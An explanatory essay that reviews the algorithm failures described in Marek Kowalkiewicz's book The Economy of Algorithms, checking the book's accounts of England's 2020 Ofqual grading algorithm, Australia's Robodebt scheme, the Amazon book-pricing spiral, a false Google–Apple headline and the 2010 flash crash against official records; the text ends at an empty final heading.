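# Algorithm failures in Marek Kowalkiewicz's The Economy of Algorithms

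## The book and the failures it describes

*The Economy of Algorithms: AI and the Rise of the Digital Minions* is a book for general readers, published in March 2024, by Marek Kowalkiewicz, a professor of the digital economy at Queensland University of Technology (QUT) in Brisbane. It is about what happens when people let algorithms make decisions or act on their behalf. Kowalkiewicz defines an algorithm as a step-by-step procedure for solving a problem or performing a computation, which need not involve artificial intelligence (AI). Many of the book's stories are about failures. School-leavers in England missed university places because of grades calculated by an algorithm, and two pricing programs on Amazon raised the price of a biology book into the millions. Kowalkiewicz concludes that algorithms are useful workers but that people should not leave them unsupervised.

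He came to the subject from the software industry. The biography accompanying UNSW Centre for Ideas' *Economy of Algorithms*, a transcript of the book's Sydney launch, lists posts at the business software company SAP, where he was founding research manager of a machine learning laboratory in Singapore, and at Microsoft Research Asia. He also led innovation teams in Silicon Valley. The book is his first, and he told the launch audience that he wrote it for people who do not normally understand algorithms.

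*The Economy of Algorithms* has nine chapters in three parts, according to Bristol University Press (2024), which publishes it outside Australasia. The first part covers the history of algorithms and their entry into commerce. The second covers daily life and work, with chapters such as "How Do You Advertise to a Fridge?" and "Can an Algorithm Take Your Job?". The third sets out nine rules for businesses and takes up 53 of the 192 pages before the notes, based on the contents list in Kowalkiewicz. La Trobe University Press published the Australian edition with Black Inc. There is also an audiobook with AI narration.

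### From tools to agents

The argument rests on a distinction between tools and agents, which Kowalkiewicz explains with a tax return in the book's introduction, *The Economy of Algorithms Is Here*. Someone who uses tax software still files the return, whereas a human tax agent files it for the client. People have mostly thought of software as a tool. Kowalkiewicz calls NASA's Perseverance rover on Mars an agent because it receives directions from Earth but also makes its own decisions. He defines agency as the power to make decisions and act on someone's behalf, and he claims that people now hand this power to technology in many more ways than they used to.

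Kowalkiewicz writes that humans did not evolve alongside autonomous tools, and that anyone who met a pickaxe that chopped by itself would suspect something divine or devilish. He thinks people may be making the same mistake about algorithms without noticing. Many programs are also too complicated for their users to explain. Kowalkiewicz spent years building recommender systems, the programs that choose a listener's next song or a viewer's next video, and he admits that he could not say why a smart speaker picks each track. So organisations delegate decisions to programs whose behaviour they cannot foresee. He reports a pattern among companies and government departments in which "they put too much power in the virtual hands of an imperfect algorithm".

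Complexity and excessive power are separate explanations of failure, though, and the book's best-known cases support the second much better than the first. When the AI researcher Toby Walsh interviewed Kowalkiewicz at the book's launch, he remarked that the English grading algorithm did exactly what its specification required, which was to reproduce the grade distribution of earlier years, and Kowalkiewicz agreed. The two Amazon pricing programs were also easy to understand, since each did one multiplication a day. Both cases went wrong because people let the results take effect without asking what the rules would do in the situation at hand. Kowalkiewicz came close to saying this when he told Walsh that the designers of algorithms do not fully understand the unintended consequences, and that the problem gets harder when a machine has learned its procedure from data.

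Since algorithms are thousands of years old, Walsh asked why their economy should be arriving only now. Kowalkiewicz's answer at the launch had three parts:

- Networks now connect algorithms with other algorithms, and with people and organisations all over the world.
- Algorithms have become more sophisticated, and this has made them more autonomous.
- Businesses have recently worked out how to make money from the connections and the sophistication.

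The last condition is easy to overlook. A program that can act alone stays a curiosity until somebody profits from letting it.

Kowalkiewicz uses "economy of algorithms" to mean an economy in which algorithms act alongside people and corporations. In the publisher's summary, it follows an economy of corporations in the twentieth century and an "economy of people", which the internet made possible, in the first two decades of the twenty-first. He wants a separate category for algorithms partly because he dislikes comparing them with humans. He argues that the category also lets people ask questions they would otherwise miss. One came from his mother, who asked how anyone would advertise to a refrigerator that decides which milk to buy. Companies already do something similar, he says, when they adjust their web pages so that Google's algorithm ranks them higher.

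The same conversation raised a drawback of talking this way. Air Canada had tried to avoid responsibility for false information from its customer-service chatbot by claiming that the chatbot was a separate entity. Kowalkiewicz took the episode as a sign that the relationship between a business and its algorithms needs clarifying. It also shows that a company may find it convenient to treat its software as an economic actor in its own right.

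Walsh suggested that the book could have been called *The Economy of AI*. Kowalkiewicz defended his title by saying that very simple programs, such as the two on Amazon, had already had large effects. He added that what counts as AI keeps changing, and that much of what he taught as AI about twenty years earlier is now considered standard algorithms and data structures. Both points seem right. Defining the problem in terms of machine learning would leave out several of his best examples.

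His other coinage is the "digital minion", after the eager and accident-prone helpers in the animated films. QUT's announcement of the book quotes him using the term for autonomous algorithms that do jobs for people, especially dull and repetitive ones. At the launch he said that minions are reliable while someone watches them, but that an owner who tells them to build a house and goes off for a coffee will come back to a fire. ADAPT's *The Economy of Algorithms, AI and the Rise of the Digital Minions* (2025), a summary of a later talk, instead stresses that the minions obey but often misread the context. A misreading is harder for a supervisor to notice than a fire, because it is visible only to someone who knows the context better than the program does.

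### The failures and how each is known

The publisher offers only the introduction and some front matter for free in English. For most of the cases, the evidence that they appear in the book therefore comes from Kowalkiewicz's public statements, his university or a reviewer.

The grading case is the exception, because he tells it in full in the introduction. In 2020 the pandemic prevented final-year school exams, and Ofqual, the exams regulator for England, used an algorithm that tied most students' grades to their school's past results. By Kowalkiewicz's figures, nearly 36 per cent of the results were one grade below the teachers' predictions and 3 per cent were two grades below. About fifteen thousand students were rejected by their first-choice university. On 16 August hundreds of them gathered outside the Department for Education in London, chanting "Fuck the algorithm!", and the next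 day Ofqual accepted the teachers' grades instead. Kowalkiewicz writes that he realised while watching these protests that algorithms had become more than sets of instructions for computers.

The introduction also lists what is to come, without names, places or dates. Kowalkiewicz writes that algorithms have lost investors' money "in unbelievable quantities" through simple programming errors, denied social-security payments to innocent citizens, and even tried to break up marriages. He also writes that they decide who goes to jail and who goes free.

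The social-security case may be Robodebt, the Australian government scheme that wrongly demanded welfare repayments based on automated income calculations. The lost money may refer to the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes. But the sources found so far do not show that the book names either one. Neither name appears in the introduction, QUT's list of case studies or the launch transcript, and searches pairing the book's title with each name found no page that places it in the book. The notes, which begin on page 193 of the Bristol edition, might identify the cases, but only licensed readers can open them or the nine chapters in the online version of *The Economy of Algorithms* (Kowalkiewicz, 2024). The online contents list does not include an index, and the library record for the Australian edition mentions bibliographical references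 but no index.

Kowalkiewicz may well discuss both Robodebt and the flash crash in the later chapters, but the hints match them only loosely. He writes of payments denied, whereas Robodebt mainly involved demanding money back from people who had already received it. The flash crash affected the whole market, and US regulators linked it to a large automated sell order, not to a simple programming error.

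Kowalkiewicz described two of the book's failures in his launch talk. He showed the audience the 2011 Amazon listing for *The Making of a Fly*, a work on genetics, and said it was in the book. Two repricing bots, programs that set a seller's price by a rule based on competitors' prices, had pushed the price to almost $24 million. He also described an attempt to run an investment fund as code, without employees, and said someone stole $2 billion from it. He said the book had more details, but he didn't name the organisation or give a date in the talk, so his statement is the only source for the figure. Other examples, including Air Canada's chatbot and a Google photo application that labelled Black people as gorillas, came up in the discussion with Walsh, but nobody said they were in the book.

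QUT's list adds San Francisco's driverless taxis, which received permission to operate around the clock on 10 August 2023. They went off the streets after one of them hit a pedestrian 53 days later. Kowalkiewicz writes in the introduction that he is finishing the book in early 2023, so he must have kept adding to the text for at least another half year.

The only source for one case is a review of the book, *What algorithms can do* (Datta, 2024), in the Indian newspaper *Business Standard*. According to the review, the New York Stock Exchange was testing a messaging system when an absurd test message, "Google buys Apple!", appeared on traders' screens. Somebody deleted it within seconds, but trading algorithms had already dealt in several million worth of Apple stock. There is little reason to doubt that the book has a story of this kind, but the details are less certain because Datta is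 inexact on other points that can be checked. The review says Ofqual's algorithm gave each school the same average grade as in 2019, while Kowalkiewicz writes of grade distributions from three prior years. It also says people asked ChatGPT for a return on $100,000, apparently describing a version of the #HustleGPT challenge, which started with $100.

Kowalkiewicz (2025) includes a smaller failure in the text of *Sterowani algorytmami*, the updated Polish edition. He had GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, write a paragraph for the first chapter, and it wrote that OpenAI had signed agreements with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Kowalkiewicz then tells the reader that he found no evidence of an agreement with Amazon and that Google was a direct competitor. He left the errors in on purpose, as a demonstration.

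The book also describes successes. Datta mentions an Apple Watch that called the emergency services for a jogger lying unconscious in rural Georgia, and a hotel chain employee who automated the work and won a promotion for saving the company millions. In the introduction, Kowalkiewicz promises to describe people who can now do jobs once closed to them. He may have in mind the Japanese cafés where people with severe disabilities serve customers through remote-controlled robots. Breen reports in *The Rise of Digital Minions and How Algorithms Are Complicating Everyday Life* that he described these cafés at a later conference. Kowalkiewicz calls himself neither a "tech evangelist" nor a "tech alarmist", and says he is aiming for a balanced picture.

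This balance depends on which stories Kowalkiewicz chose, and he chose them because they were compelling. Readers can learn from them how an algorithm fails, but not how often algorithms fail or whether people would have done better in the same job. In the introduction he says his scenarios come from his own work with businesses and governments, but he told QUT that he also used cases readers might have seen in the news. Nearly all the named failures are news cases, and several are easier to check because other people investigated them in detail.

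### Reception and the Polish edition

Datta found the book entertaining, thought-provoking and well written, and thought it right that it raises more questions than it can answer. Datta was less enthusiastic about the nine rules, and suspected that all of them except the advice to stay curious could change. Most of the other published praise comes from endorsements that the publisher collected, including some from people at Apple, Adobe and Siemens. Walsh also wrote one, and at the launch he declared a conflict of interest because he and Kowalkiewicz share a publisher and an agent.

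Katarzyna Mironowicz translated the Polish edition, whose title means roughly "Steered by Algorithms", then polished each chapter with Kowalkiewicz and Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The publisher, MT Biznes, advertises practical business tools at the end of every chapter and examples from the Polish market. In this edition, Kowalkiewicz writes mainly for managers. After telling the Ofqual story, he asks them to imagine losing a tender because an algorithm has judged their company on its previous management's record.

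The list of harms in the introduction has changed as well. The Polish text adds algorithms that discriminate against women in recruitment and drops the line about social-security payments. It also says that algorithms send innocent people to prison, a much stronger claim than the English text's statement that they decide who goes to jail, and the introduction offers no case to support it. The protesters' role has changed too. They were victims who won in the 2024 version, and they are still victims at the start of the 2025 introduction. By its end, though, Kowalkiewicz predicts that companies which learn to work with algorithms will dominate their industries, while the rest will be protesting outside ministries and wondering what went wrong.

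He has also revised his view of #HustleGPT, in which people followed ChatGPT's instructions for turning $100 into as much money as possible. After 60 days the participants counted 275 start-ups, 23 of which were earning anything. At the Sydney launch Kowalkiewicz said that #HustleGPT had collapsed at about the time the book went to print. In the Polish edition he reports that the hashtag has disappeared, but argues that this is the opposite of failure, because businesses now use such programs so routinely that nobody needs it. That may accurately describe what businesses do in 2025, but it does not change the results of the 252 start-ups that had no earnings.

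## Exam grades and welfare debts: what the official records show

Ofqual published the formulas behind England's 2020 grades, and a Royal Commission, the Federal Court of Australia and an anti-corruption agency have all examined Robodebt. Kowalkiewicz's book may not discuss Robodebt, but the scheme is a good test of his diagnosis because a very simple algorithm had great power over people's money.

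### How Ofqual calculated the grades

The wish to hold grades steady came from the government. According to Ofqual's interim technical report, *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications*, the Secretary of State cancelled the summer exams on 18 March 2020. Five days later he told Parliament that grades should follow a similar pattern to other years, and a formal direction to Ofqual followed on 3 April.

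Schools then submitted, for every pupil in every subject, the grade the pupil would most likely have achieved and the pupil's rank within the school. Ofqual wanted the ranks because research suggests that teachers are better at ordering pupils than at predicting their grades. The predictions were generous. At A level, the exams that decide university places, they would have raised the share of A* grades from 7.7 to 13.9 per cent in a single year.

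For most pupils the method therefore ignored the teachers' grades and used only the ranks. For one A-level subject at one school, it worked like this:

1. Take the school's results in the subject over the previous three years and find the percentage of pupils who reached each grade or better. Call this *c*.
2. Use national data to predict results from pupils' earlier exams (GCSEs, usually taken at 16). Do this for the school's past pupils, which gives *p*, and for this year's pupils, which gives *q*.
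3. Adjust the school's history for the difference between the two groups: *P* = *c* + *r*(*q* − *p*). Here *r* is the share of pupils with usable GCSE records, taken from the past or the current group, whichever share is lower.
4. Turn *P* into a number of places at each grade and fill them in the teachers' rank order.
5. Shift the grade boundaries nationally, so that each subject's overall results come close to the national prediction.

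In Ofqual's own example, 6.7 per cent of a school's past pupils had an A*. This year's pupils had slightly better GCSEs, so *q* (6.5) was higher than *p* (5.2). The value of *r* was 0.89. The formula gives 6.7 + 0.89 × (6.5 − 5.2), or about 7.9 per cent. With 35 pupils, that made three A* grades, which went to the top three pupils in the ranking.

Now take a class of 25 at a school where none of the previous 75 pupils got an A. If the class's GCSE results resemble those of earlier years, *q* equals *p* and there are no A grades to give out. Hard work could move a pupil up the ranking, but even the top pupil would get a B at best, including when the teachers had predicted an A.

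Kowalkiewicz slightly overstates this as an absolute rule that no A grades in three years meant no A grades in 2020. In Ofqual's example table, a pupil from the top tenth at GCSE has a 78.6 per cent chance of an A or better, against 6.7 per cent for a pupil from the fifth tenth. Suppose this year's top pupil in the class of 25 came from the top tenth, and everyone else, including the pupils in earlier years, came from the fifth. If all the GCSE records are usable, that one pupil raises the prediction by about 2.9 percentage points, or 0.7 of a pupil, which rounds to one A. So a school without any A grades could get one if its best pupil had already excelled at 16, but a pupil with ordinary GCSEs who had improved enormously since then would not raise the prediction in this way.

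### Checking the book's account

Kowalkiewicz makes a larger mistake about small groups, writing that only teachers' predictions counted where fifteen or fewer students were taking a subject. Ofqual used teachers' grades alone for scores below 5, blended them with the statistics for scores between 5 and 15, and used the statistics alone above 15. The score was the harmonic mean (an average that stays close to the smaller number) of the number of students entered this year and the total entered over the earlier years, not the class size. For a subject with a steady intake and three earlier years of results, the score is one and a half times the yearly entry.

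| Pupils per year | Score | Weight of teachers' grades |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.5 | 100% |
| 5 | 7.5 | 75% |
| 7 | 10.5 | 45% |
| 10 | 15 | 0% |
| 15 | 22.5 | 0% |

A group that stayed at fifteen students from year to year got no benefit from its teachers' predictions, although Kowalkiewicz says its grades depended entirely on them. Teachers' predictions alone determined grades only in groups of about three students, or where a school had no history in the subject.

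Kowalkiewicz is right that small groups gained, and private schools with them. The share of A-level grades at A or above rose by 4.7 percentage points at independent schools, 2.0 at comprehensives and only 0.3 at sixth-form and further education colleges. Ofqual pointed out that such changes differ between types of school every year, and its equality analyses found no evidence that the process had introduced bias. But it had expected teachers' grades to be generous in small groups. It could have offset this nationally by lowering grades in larger groups, but decided that would be worse. The use of teachers' grades also varied greatly by subject. They carried some weight at 98 per cent of the schools and colleges entering pupils for German, but at only 29 per cent of those entering pupils for mathematics.

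Kowalkiewicz's percentages are consistent with Ofqual's figures, which show that 35.6 per cent of A-level grades were one grade below the teachers' prediction and 3.3 per cent were two grades below. These are shares of 718,276 grades. Most students took several subjects, so the percentage of students who lost at least one grade must have been higher. The share of grades at A or above still rose, from 25.2 per cent in 2019 to 27.6 per cent in 2020. The technical report does not cover admissions, so it cannot confirm his figure for rejected university applicants.

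After the reversal, students received the teachers' grade or the calculated one, whichever was higher, according to Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020). Kowalkiewicz's account, in which the teachers' grades replaced the calculated ones, is therefore also slightly inaccurate. The algorithm had raised about 2.2 per cent of A-level grades, roughly 16,000, and the students who received them kept the increase.

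### Who was at fault in England

Boris Johnson, then prime minister, blamed a "mutant algorithm". Toby Walsh pointed out in the UNSW Centre for Ideas conversation that nothing had mutated. In *Four things government must learn from the A-level algorithm fiasco*, written for the British think tank the Institute for Government, Freeguard argues that blaming the algorithm is too easy. People chose the rules and the data, and the Royal Statistical Society and Parliament's Education Select Committee had warned them about the likely problems.

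This criticism is correct, but it applies to Kowalkiewicz less than it seems to, because he already blames the organisations when he writes that they put too much power into the hands of an imperfect algorithm. However, the word "imperfect" wrongly suggests that a better program would have solved the problem, since a flawless program with the same instructions would have refused the same pupil an A.

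Freeguard, citing Ofqual's own analysis, says the algorithm got one grade in three wrong even in history, its most accurate subject. Ofqual preferred a looser measure, the share of predictions within one grade of the real result. In tests on 2019 data, that share was above 90 per cent in 51 of 55 A-level subjects. Ofqual also argued that ordinary marking is about as inconsistent. The tests assumed that the teachers' rankings were correct, so they probably overstate the algorithm's accuracy. The comparison with marking also overlooks that an examiner has read the pupil's work and a second examiner can re-read it, whereas in 2020 there were no exam scripts to read. Schools could appeal some grades, but Freeguard feared the cost would fall hardest on disadvantaged pupils.

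Ofqual's staff did supervise the algorithm. They tested several models, looked for effects on different groups of pupils and had the grades about a week before the students did. But they mostly checked totals and averages, which looked reasonable. Such checks cannot find one excellent pupil at a school with a poor record. Walsh doubts that even a perfect algorithm would have prevented the anger, because too much depends on school-leaving grades. He may be right, but that criticism applies to exams as much as to algorithms.

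### Robodebt and income averaging

Robodebt also used a group figure where the individual one mattered, in this case average income across a year's fortnights instead of income in each fortnight. The scheme ran from about July 2015 to November 2019. Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the Federal Court judgment on the latest settlement, describes how it worked. The Department of Human Services took a welfare recipient's income from tax records, spread it evenly over a period and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight. If the figures differed, the person had to explain why. Anyone who didn't supply enough information got a debt, which the government could collect from future benefits, tax returns or bank accounts.

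Suppose someone earns $2,000 a fortnight for the first half of a year, or $26,000 in total, then loses the job and claims benefit for the other 13 fortnights. Suppose also that the benefit is $600 a fortnight, minus 50 cents for each dollar earned above $200 in that fortnight, a much simpler rule than the real one. The person earns nothing while unemployed, so the correct payment is the full $600 each fortnight, or $7,800 in total.

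Averaging spreads the same $26,000 across the year as $1,000 a fortnight. Under the rule, that income reduces the benefit by $400, to $200. The calculation therefore shows an overpayment of $400 in each of the 13 fortnights and produces a debt of $5,200, although the person reported everything truthfully and owes nothing.

Averaging is accurate only when a person's earnings are even, and many people on benefits have irregular work. The calculation was also hard to prove wrong. The scheme reached back to the 2010–11 financial year, according to the Robodebt Royal Commission's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, a summary of its report, so some people would have needed payslips from jobs they had left years earlier. The Commission concluded that averaging, as the scheme used it, was inaccurate and did not comply with the Social Security Act.

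Beach found that the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from some 381,000 of them. The claims averaged roughly A$4,000 per person. The Prime Minister of Australia's statement *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* gives a figure of more than 500,000 victims but does not explain the higher count. The deductions from later benefits make the scheme fit Kowalkiewicz's phrase about denied payments slightly better, but not well enough to establish that he meant this scheme.

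### What officials knew

The Law Society Journal's *Crude, cruel and unlawful* recounts that a departmental minute of June 2014 identified no legal obstacle to the scheme. In November, before the scheme started, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, a separate department, advised that averaging was inconsistent with the legislation. The Commissioner found no evidence that this advice reached Human Services at the time.

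By early 2015, however, the warning had reached ministers in some form. The Royal Commission passages quoted by Beach describe a minute saying the plan would need a change in the law. Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services, signed it on 20 February and agreed that the two departments should work on the necessary changes. By 3 March the draft proposal for Cabinet said no legislation was required. It didn't mention averaging and falsely stated that the method of assessing income would stay the same. Cabinet approved the scheme, and the government expected the wider budget package to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly from Robodebt.

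The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* has since examined six people whom the Royal Commission referred to it. It found that two engaged in serious corrupt conduct and that the other four did not engage in corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell intentionally misled Department of Social Services officers in 2015, while they were preparing the Cabinet submission. Serena Wilson intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, during a 2017 inquiry into Robodebt. The Anti-Corruption Commission did not refer anyone to prosecutors, because key admissions from its investigation are inadmissible in criminal proceedings. SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt* reports that the commission attributed Morrison's failure to notice the misleading advice to shortcomings in the departments.

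The government stopped raising debts solely from averages in November 2019. It settled a class action for about A$112 million and reduced the debts based on averaging to zero. The Royal Commission then made public documents that helped the claimants reopen the case and allege that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. On 23 June 2026 the court approved a second settlement of up to A$548.5 million, of which A$475 million is compensation. No trial decided the new allegation, but Beach wrote that the government's lack of a proper legal basis was certainly clear by 2017.

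About 125,000 people have registered for a share of the settlement, according to Garbutt-Young's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*. Many can choose between a fixed payment of A$1,000 or A$1,750 and an individual assessment, which can include up to A$50,000 for psychiatric injury. The settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt materially contributed to that death. The first payments are expected before the end of 2026, according to the Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax*.

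### Missing supervision or willing supervisors

Individual debts did lack supervision. The Royal Commission called the removal of "the human element" a key factor in the harm, in a passage quoted by IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*. Debts based on wrong data went out without any review, according to another passage in CDOTrends' *The Robodebt Scandal*. This is the best evidence for Kowalkiewicz's diagnosis, since a calculation was enough to create a debt unless the person disproved it.

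But bringing back staff to check the debts would not necessarily have helped. An officer told to treat the average as income would have approved the $5,200 debt in the example, because the arithmetic is correct. The check works only if the officer has to find out what the person earned in each fortnight before demanding money. Nataliya Ilyushina, quoted in RMIT's *Robodebt Royal Commission final report is handed down*, compares Robodebt to giving a task to an underqualified employee and blames people for misjudging the machine's limits. She is right to blame people, but her comparison understates their fault, because the program averaged correctly and a skilled employee with the same instructions would have produced the same false debts.

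Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions, repeatedly rejected averaging as a basis for a debt, but the government kept using it. According to the Royal Commission's overview, reproduced by Self-Employed Australia, the tribunal, the Ombudsman, the privacy regulator and the office overseeing government lawyers all failed to hinder the scheme. The tribunal reached the right answer, but the departments did not apply its decisions generally, while the Ombudsman was working with misleading information.

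Monash Lens' *Automation, uncertainty, and the Robodebt scheme* suggests that people trusted the system's output partly because they were uncomfortable with uncertainty, which may help explain why so few people inside the government stopped the scheme. Politics seems a better explanation for the senior officials. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) stresses the Commission's view that Robodebt was a product of a political culture in which Morrison appeared as a "welfare cop". The proposal also promised large savings, and mentioning averaging to Cabinet would have raised the awkward question of legislation. Some officials hid the problem from others, so it would be unfair to say that everyone in charge knowingly let the scheme run, but enough people had seen the warnings to stop it.

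Kowalkiewicz's diagnosis only partly fits Robodebt. The calculation had too much power, but officials kept using it for years after they had good reason to doubt that it was lawful. They did not need to understand a complicated program to see that problem.

The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) recommends giving people affected by automated decision-making a clear way to seek review and a plain explanation of how the process works. It also recommends that departments make their algorithms available to independent experts, and that the government consider creating a body to audit such systems. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, the legal scholar Terry Carney argues that the reforms protect individual rights better but do little about the structural causes of the harm. The history of the legal advice supports him, because government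 lawyers had found the flaw in Robodebt before the first debt went out. An auditor would have found it quickly too, but would also have needed the power to stop the scheme, and the Commission's recommendation mentions only the power to monitor and audit.

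## Pricing and trading programs: what prices and logs show

Outsiders know how the price of *The Making of a Fly* came about because a biologist kept reloading an Amazon page. No royal commission investigated it. Prices and trading records can show very precisely what programs did, but rarely why their owners set them up that way.

### The Making of a Fly

Michael Eisen, a biologist at the University of California, Berkeley, told the story in a blog post of 22 April 2011, *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*. A member of his laboratory wanted another copy of the book, which was out of print. Amazon listed 15 used copies from $35.54 and two new ones from $1,730,045.91. Two established sellers, profnath and bordeebook, were offering the new copies.

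Eisen followed the prices and worked out a rule for each seller. Once a day, profnath set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's new one. In his talk at the UNSW Centre for Ideas, Kowalkiewicz rounded these figures to 99 and 127 per cent.

With the rounded figures, each full round multiplies both prices by 0.99 × 1.27, or about 1.257, so a book that starts at $100 passes $23 million in the 54th round. With Eisen's exact figures, the multiplier is about 1.268 and the book passes $23 million in the 52nd round. At one round a day, both take less than two months.

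In general, if one seller multiplies its rival's price by *a* and the other by *b*, a starting price *P* becomes *P* × (*ab*)ⁿ after *n* rounds. Prices grow exponentially if *ab* is greater than one, fall if it is less than one and stay the same if it equals one. The starting price affects only how long prices take to reach a given level.

| Cheaper seller's multiplier | Dearer seller's multiplier | Product | What happens to a $100 book |
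|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1.27 | 1.2573 | Passes $23 million in 54 rounds |
| 0.9983 | 1.270589 | 1.2684 | Passes $23 million in 52 rounds |
| 0.9983 | 1.01 | 1.0083 | Passes $23 million in about 1,500 rounds |
| 0.9983 | 0.9983 | 0.9966 | Halves in about 204 rounds |

Eisen's rules fit the prices very closely. Starting from the $1.73 million listing, they give a price for bordeebook's copy two rounds later that is within $2 of the $3,536,675.57 Eisen saw. After eight more rounds, the calculated price is within $50 of the peak that bordeebook's copy reached on 18 April.

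The sellers' reasons are less certain. Eisen supposed that profnath had a copy and wanted to undercut every other seller slightly. Bordeebook's practice of always charging 27 per cent more is harder to explain. Eisen's preferred guess was that bordeebook did not own the book and relied on its better customer ratings to attract a buyer. It would then have bought profnath's copy and kept the difference. Kowalkiewicz believes this too, but neither had evidence from the seller.

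Kowalkiewicz also told the audience that the bots did not realise they were the only sellers, but the 15 used copies were also for sale. A bot that undercut the cheapest of those could never have priced its copy above about $35. The rules must have compared new copies only, or perhaps only certain sellers.

On 19 April profnath's price fell to $106.23, and bordeebook's then fell to $134.97. Eisen and Kowalkiewicz both concluded that a person had stepped in, and they are probably right. But $134.97 is again 1.270589 times profnath's price, so bordeebook's rule was still running. Unless profnath had changed its rule as well as its price, the spiral could have started again the next day.

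The harm seems to have been very small, since Eisen does not mention a buyer and anyone who wanted to read the book could get a used copy. A slower spiral might do more damage. If bordeebook had added only 1 per cent, the price would have doubled about every 84 days, and customers might have paid it because no single price looked absurd. A different kind of discount might not have helped. *Sellers on Amazon use automatic tools which pushed a book on flies* (Hern, 2012) quotes a *Financial Times* report that sellers could set their prices to stay, for example, $1 below a rival's. If the rival added 27 per cent, the price would still rise for any book that started above about $4.70.

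Neither program malfunctioned, and each rule was harmless if the rival's price did not change. The fault came from the combination of the two rules, so neither seller could have found it by testing its own program alone.

### The false headline about Apple

Datta writes that the false news of Google buying Apple came from a test at the New York Stock Exchange. News reports from 10 October 2017 describe what must be the same incident, but place it at Dow Jones, the publisher of *The Wall Street Journal*. According to Gizmodo's *Accidental Dow Jones News Report Claims Google to Buy Apple*, the company accidentally published test data on its newswire between 9:34 and 9:36 a.m. One story reported that Google was buying Apple for $9 billion under an arrangement in Steve Jobs's will. Talking Biz News listed another headline, "DJ Google Says Yay".

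The mix-up may be Datta's or Kowalkiewicz's, and it is easy to make because Dow Jones is also the name of a well-known index of American shares. The claim that somebody deleted the message within seconds also looks wrong, because the headlines ran over two minutes and Dow Jones was still removing them when it issued its first statement.

It is harder to establish whether trading programs acted on the news. 9to5Mac reported that Apple's shares briefly jumped to $158 before returning to about $156. AppleInsider's *Dow Jones blames 'technical error' for news claiming Google would buy Apple* gives a much smaller rise, from $155.98 to $156.47, and City A.M.'s *Dow Jones newswire reports false story on Google buying Apple* says the shares were mostly unmoved. 9to5Mac thought computers had almost certainly caused the jump, since no person would have believed the story. That is plausible, but the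 share price does not show who was buying, and a person could also have bought in the hope that programs would buy in response to the story.

Datta's figure of several million worth of Apple stock is not much evidence either. Trades of that size were ordinary for Apple, which was worth more than $850 billion at the time. The supposed offer was also only about 1 per cent of Apple's market value, so a program that took it literally should have sold. Buying makes sense only if the program reacts to takeover news without comparing the offer with the current price.

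Programs of this kind did have access to the news. Fortune (2013) reported that Dow Jones and Thomson Reuters were selling their articles in a tagged form that trading algorithms could process. The article followed a false tweet from the Associated Press's account about a bombing at the White House. The market dropped 140 points within minutes of the tweet and recovered just as fast. This is a clearer example of a false report moving prices, although people also read the tweet.

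### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The 2010 flash crash may not be in Kowalkiewicz's book, but the records of it are far more detailed than those of the Apple headline. *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) reports that the Dow Jones index lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes and recovered nearly all of them in the next fifteen. No news explained the fall. A Reuters report carried by NBC 5 put the temporary loss at nearly $1 trillion.

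The two US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated together. Their staff published their findings on 30 September, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010). Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote the central account at length in another paper called *The Flash Crash*.

At 2:32 p.m., the market was already volatile and buyers were getting scarce. A fund manager, later identified as Waddell & Reed, then started selling 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion to protect its shareholdings. The E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. The firm used a program set to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time".

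The weakness of this rule is that volume can rise even when no more people want to keep what they buy. If traders exchange 50,000 contracts in one minute, the program's sales target for the next minute is 4,500. If the buyers quickly resell to each other and the volume doubles, the target rises to 9,000, although there may be no new investor willing to hold any of those contracts.

Many of the E-mini's busiest traders quickly resold what they bought. Kirilenko and colleagues examined records from more than 15,000 trading accounts and classed 16 of them as high-frequency traders. These accounts made up about 29 per cent of the day's volume, but together they never held more than about 4,000 contracts. Slower market makers never held more than 1,500. As prices fell, long-term investors sold about 34,000 more contracts than other long-term investors bought, far more than the high-frequency traders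 and market makers could absorb together.

Other traders made up much of the difference by buying E-minis and selling shares or index funds to offset them, which passed the selling pressure to the stock market. Shortly before the low point, the high-frequency traders also sold about 2,000 of the contracts they had accumulated, and prices fell further. By 2:45:28, buy orders remained for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 per cent of the number that morning.

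According to testimony to the Senate Banking Committee (2010), several traders sold a total of 1,100 contracts in the last half-second before trading paused, and the price fell by 12.75 points. This triggered a safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) that paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Traders could still submit and cancel orders during the pause, but no trades went through. Prices steadied when trading resumed and were almost back to their earlier level by 3:08. The safeguard was automatic and acted faster than a supervisor could have understood the problem.

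Many individual shares kept falling after the pause. Small investors often leave stop-loss orders, which automatically sell a share once its price drops to a chosen level, and these orders now reached a market with hardly any buyers. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60 per cent above or below those of 2:40. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from about $40 to one cent and recovered within minutes. Exchanges later cancelled some of the trades, but for a while they did real harm, which the pricing of *The Making of a Fly* never did.

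### The dispute over what caused the crash

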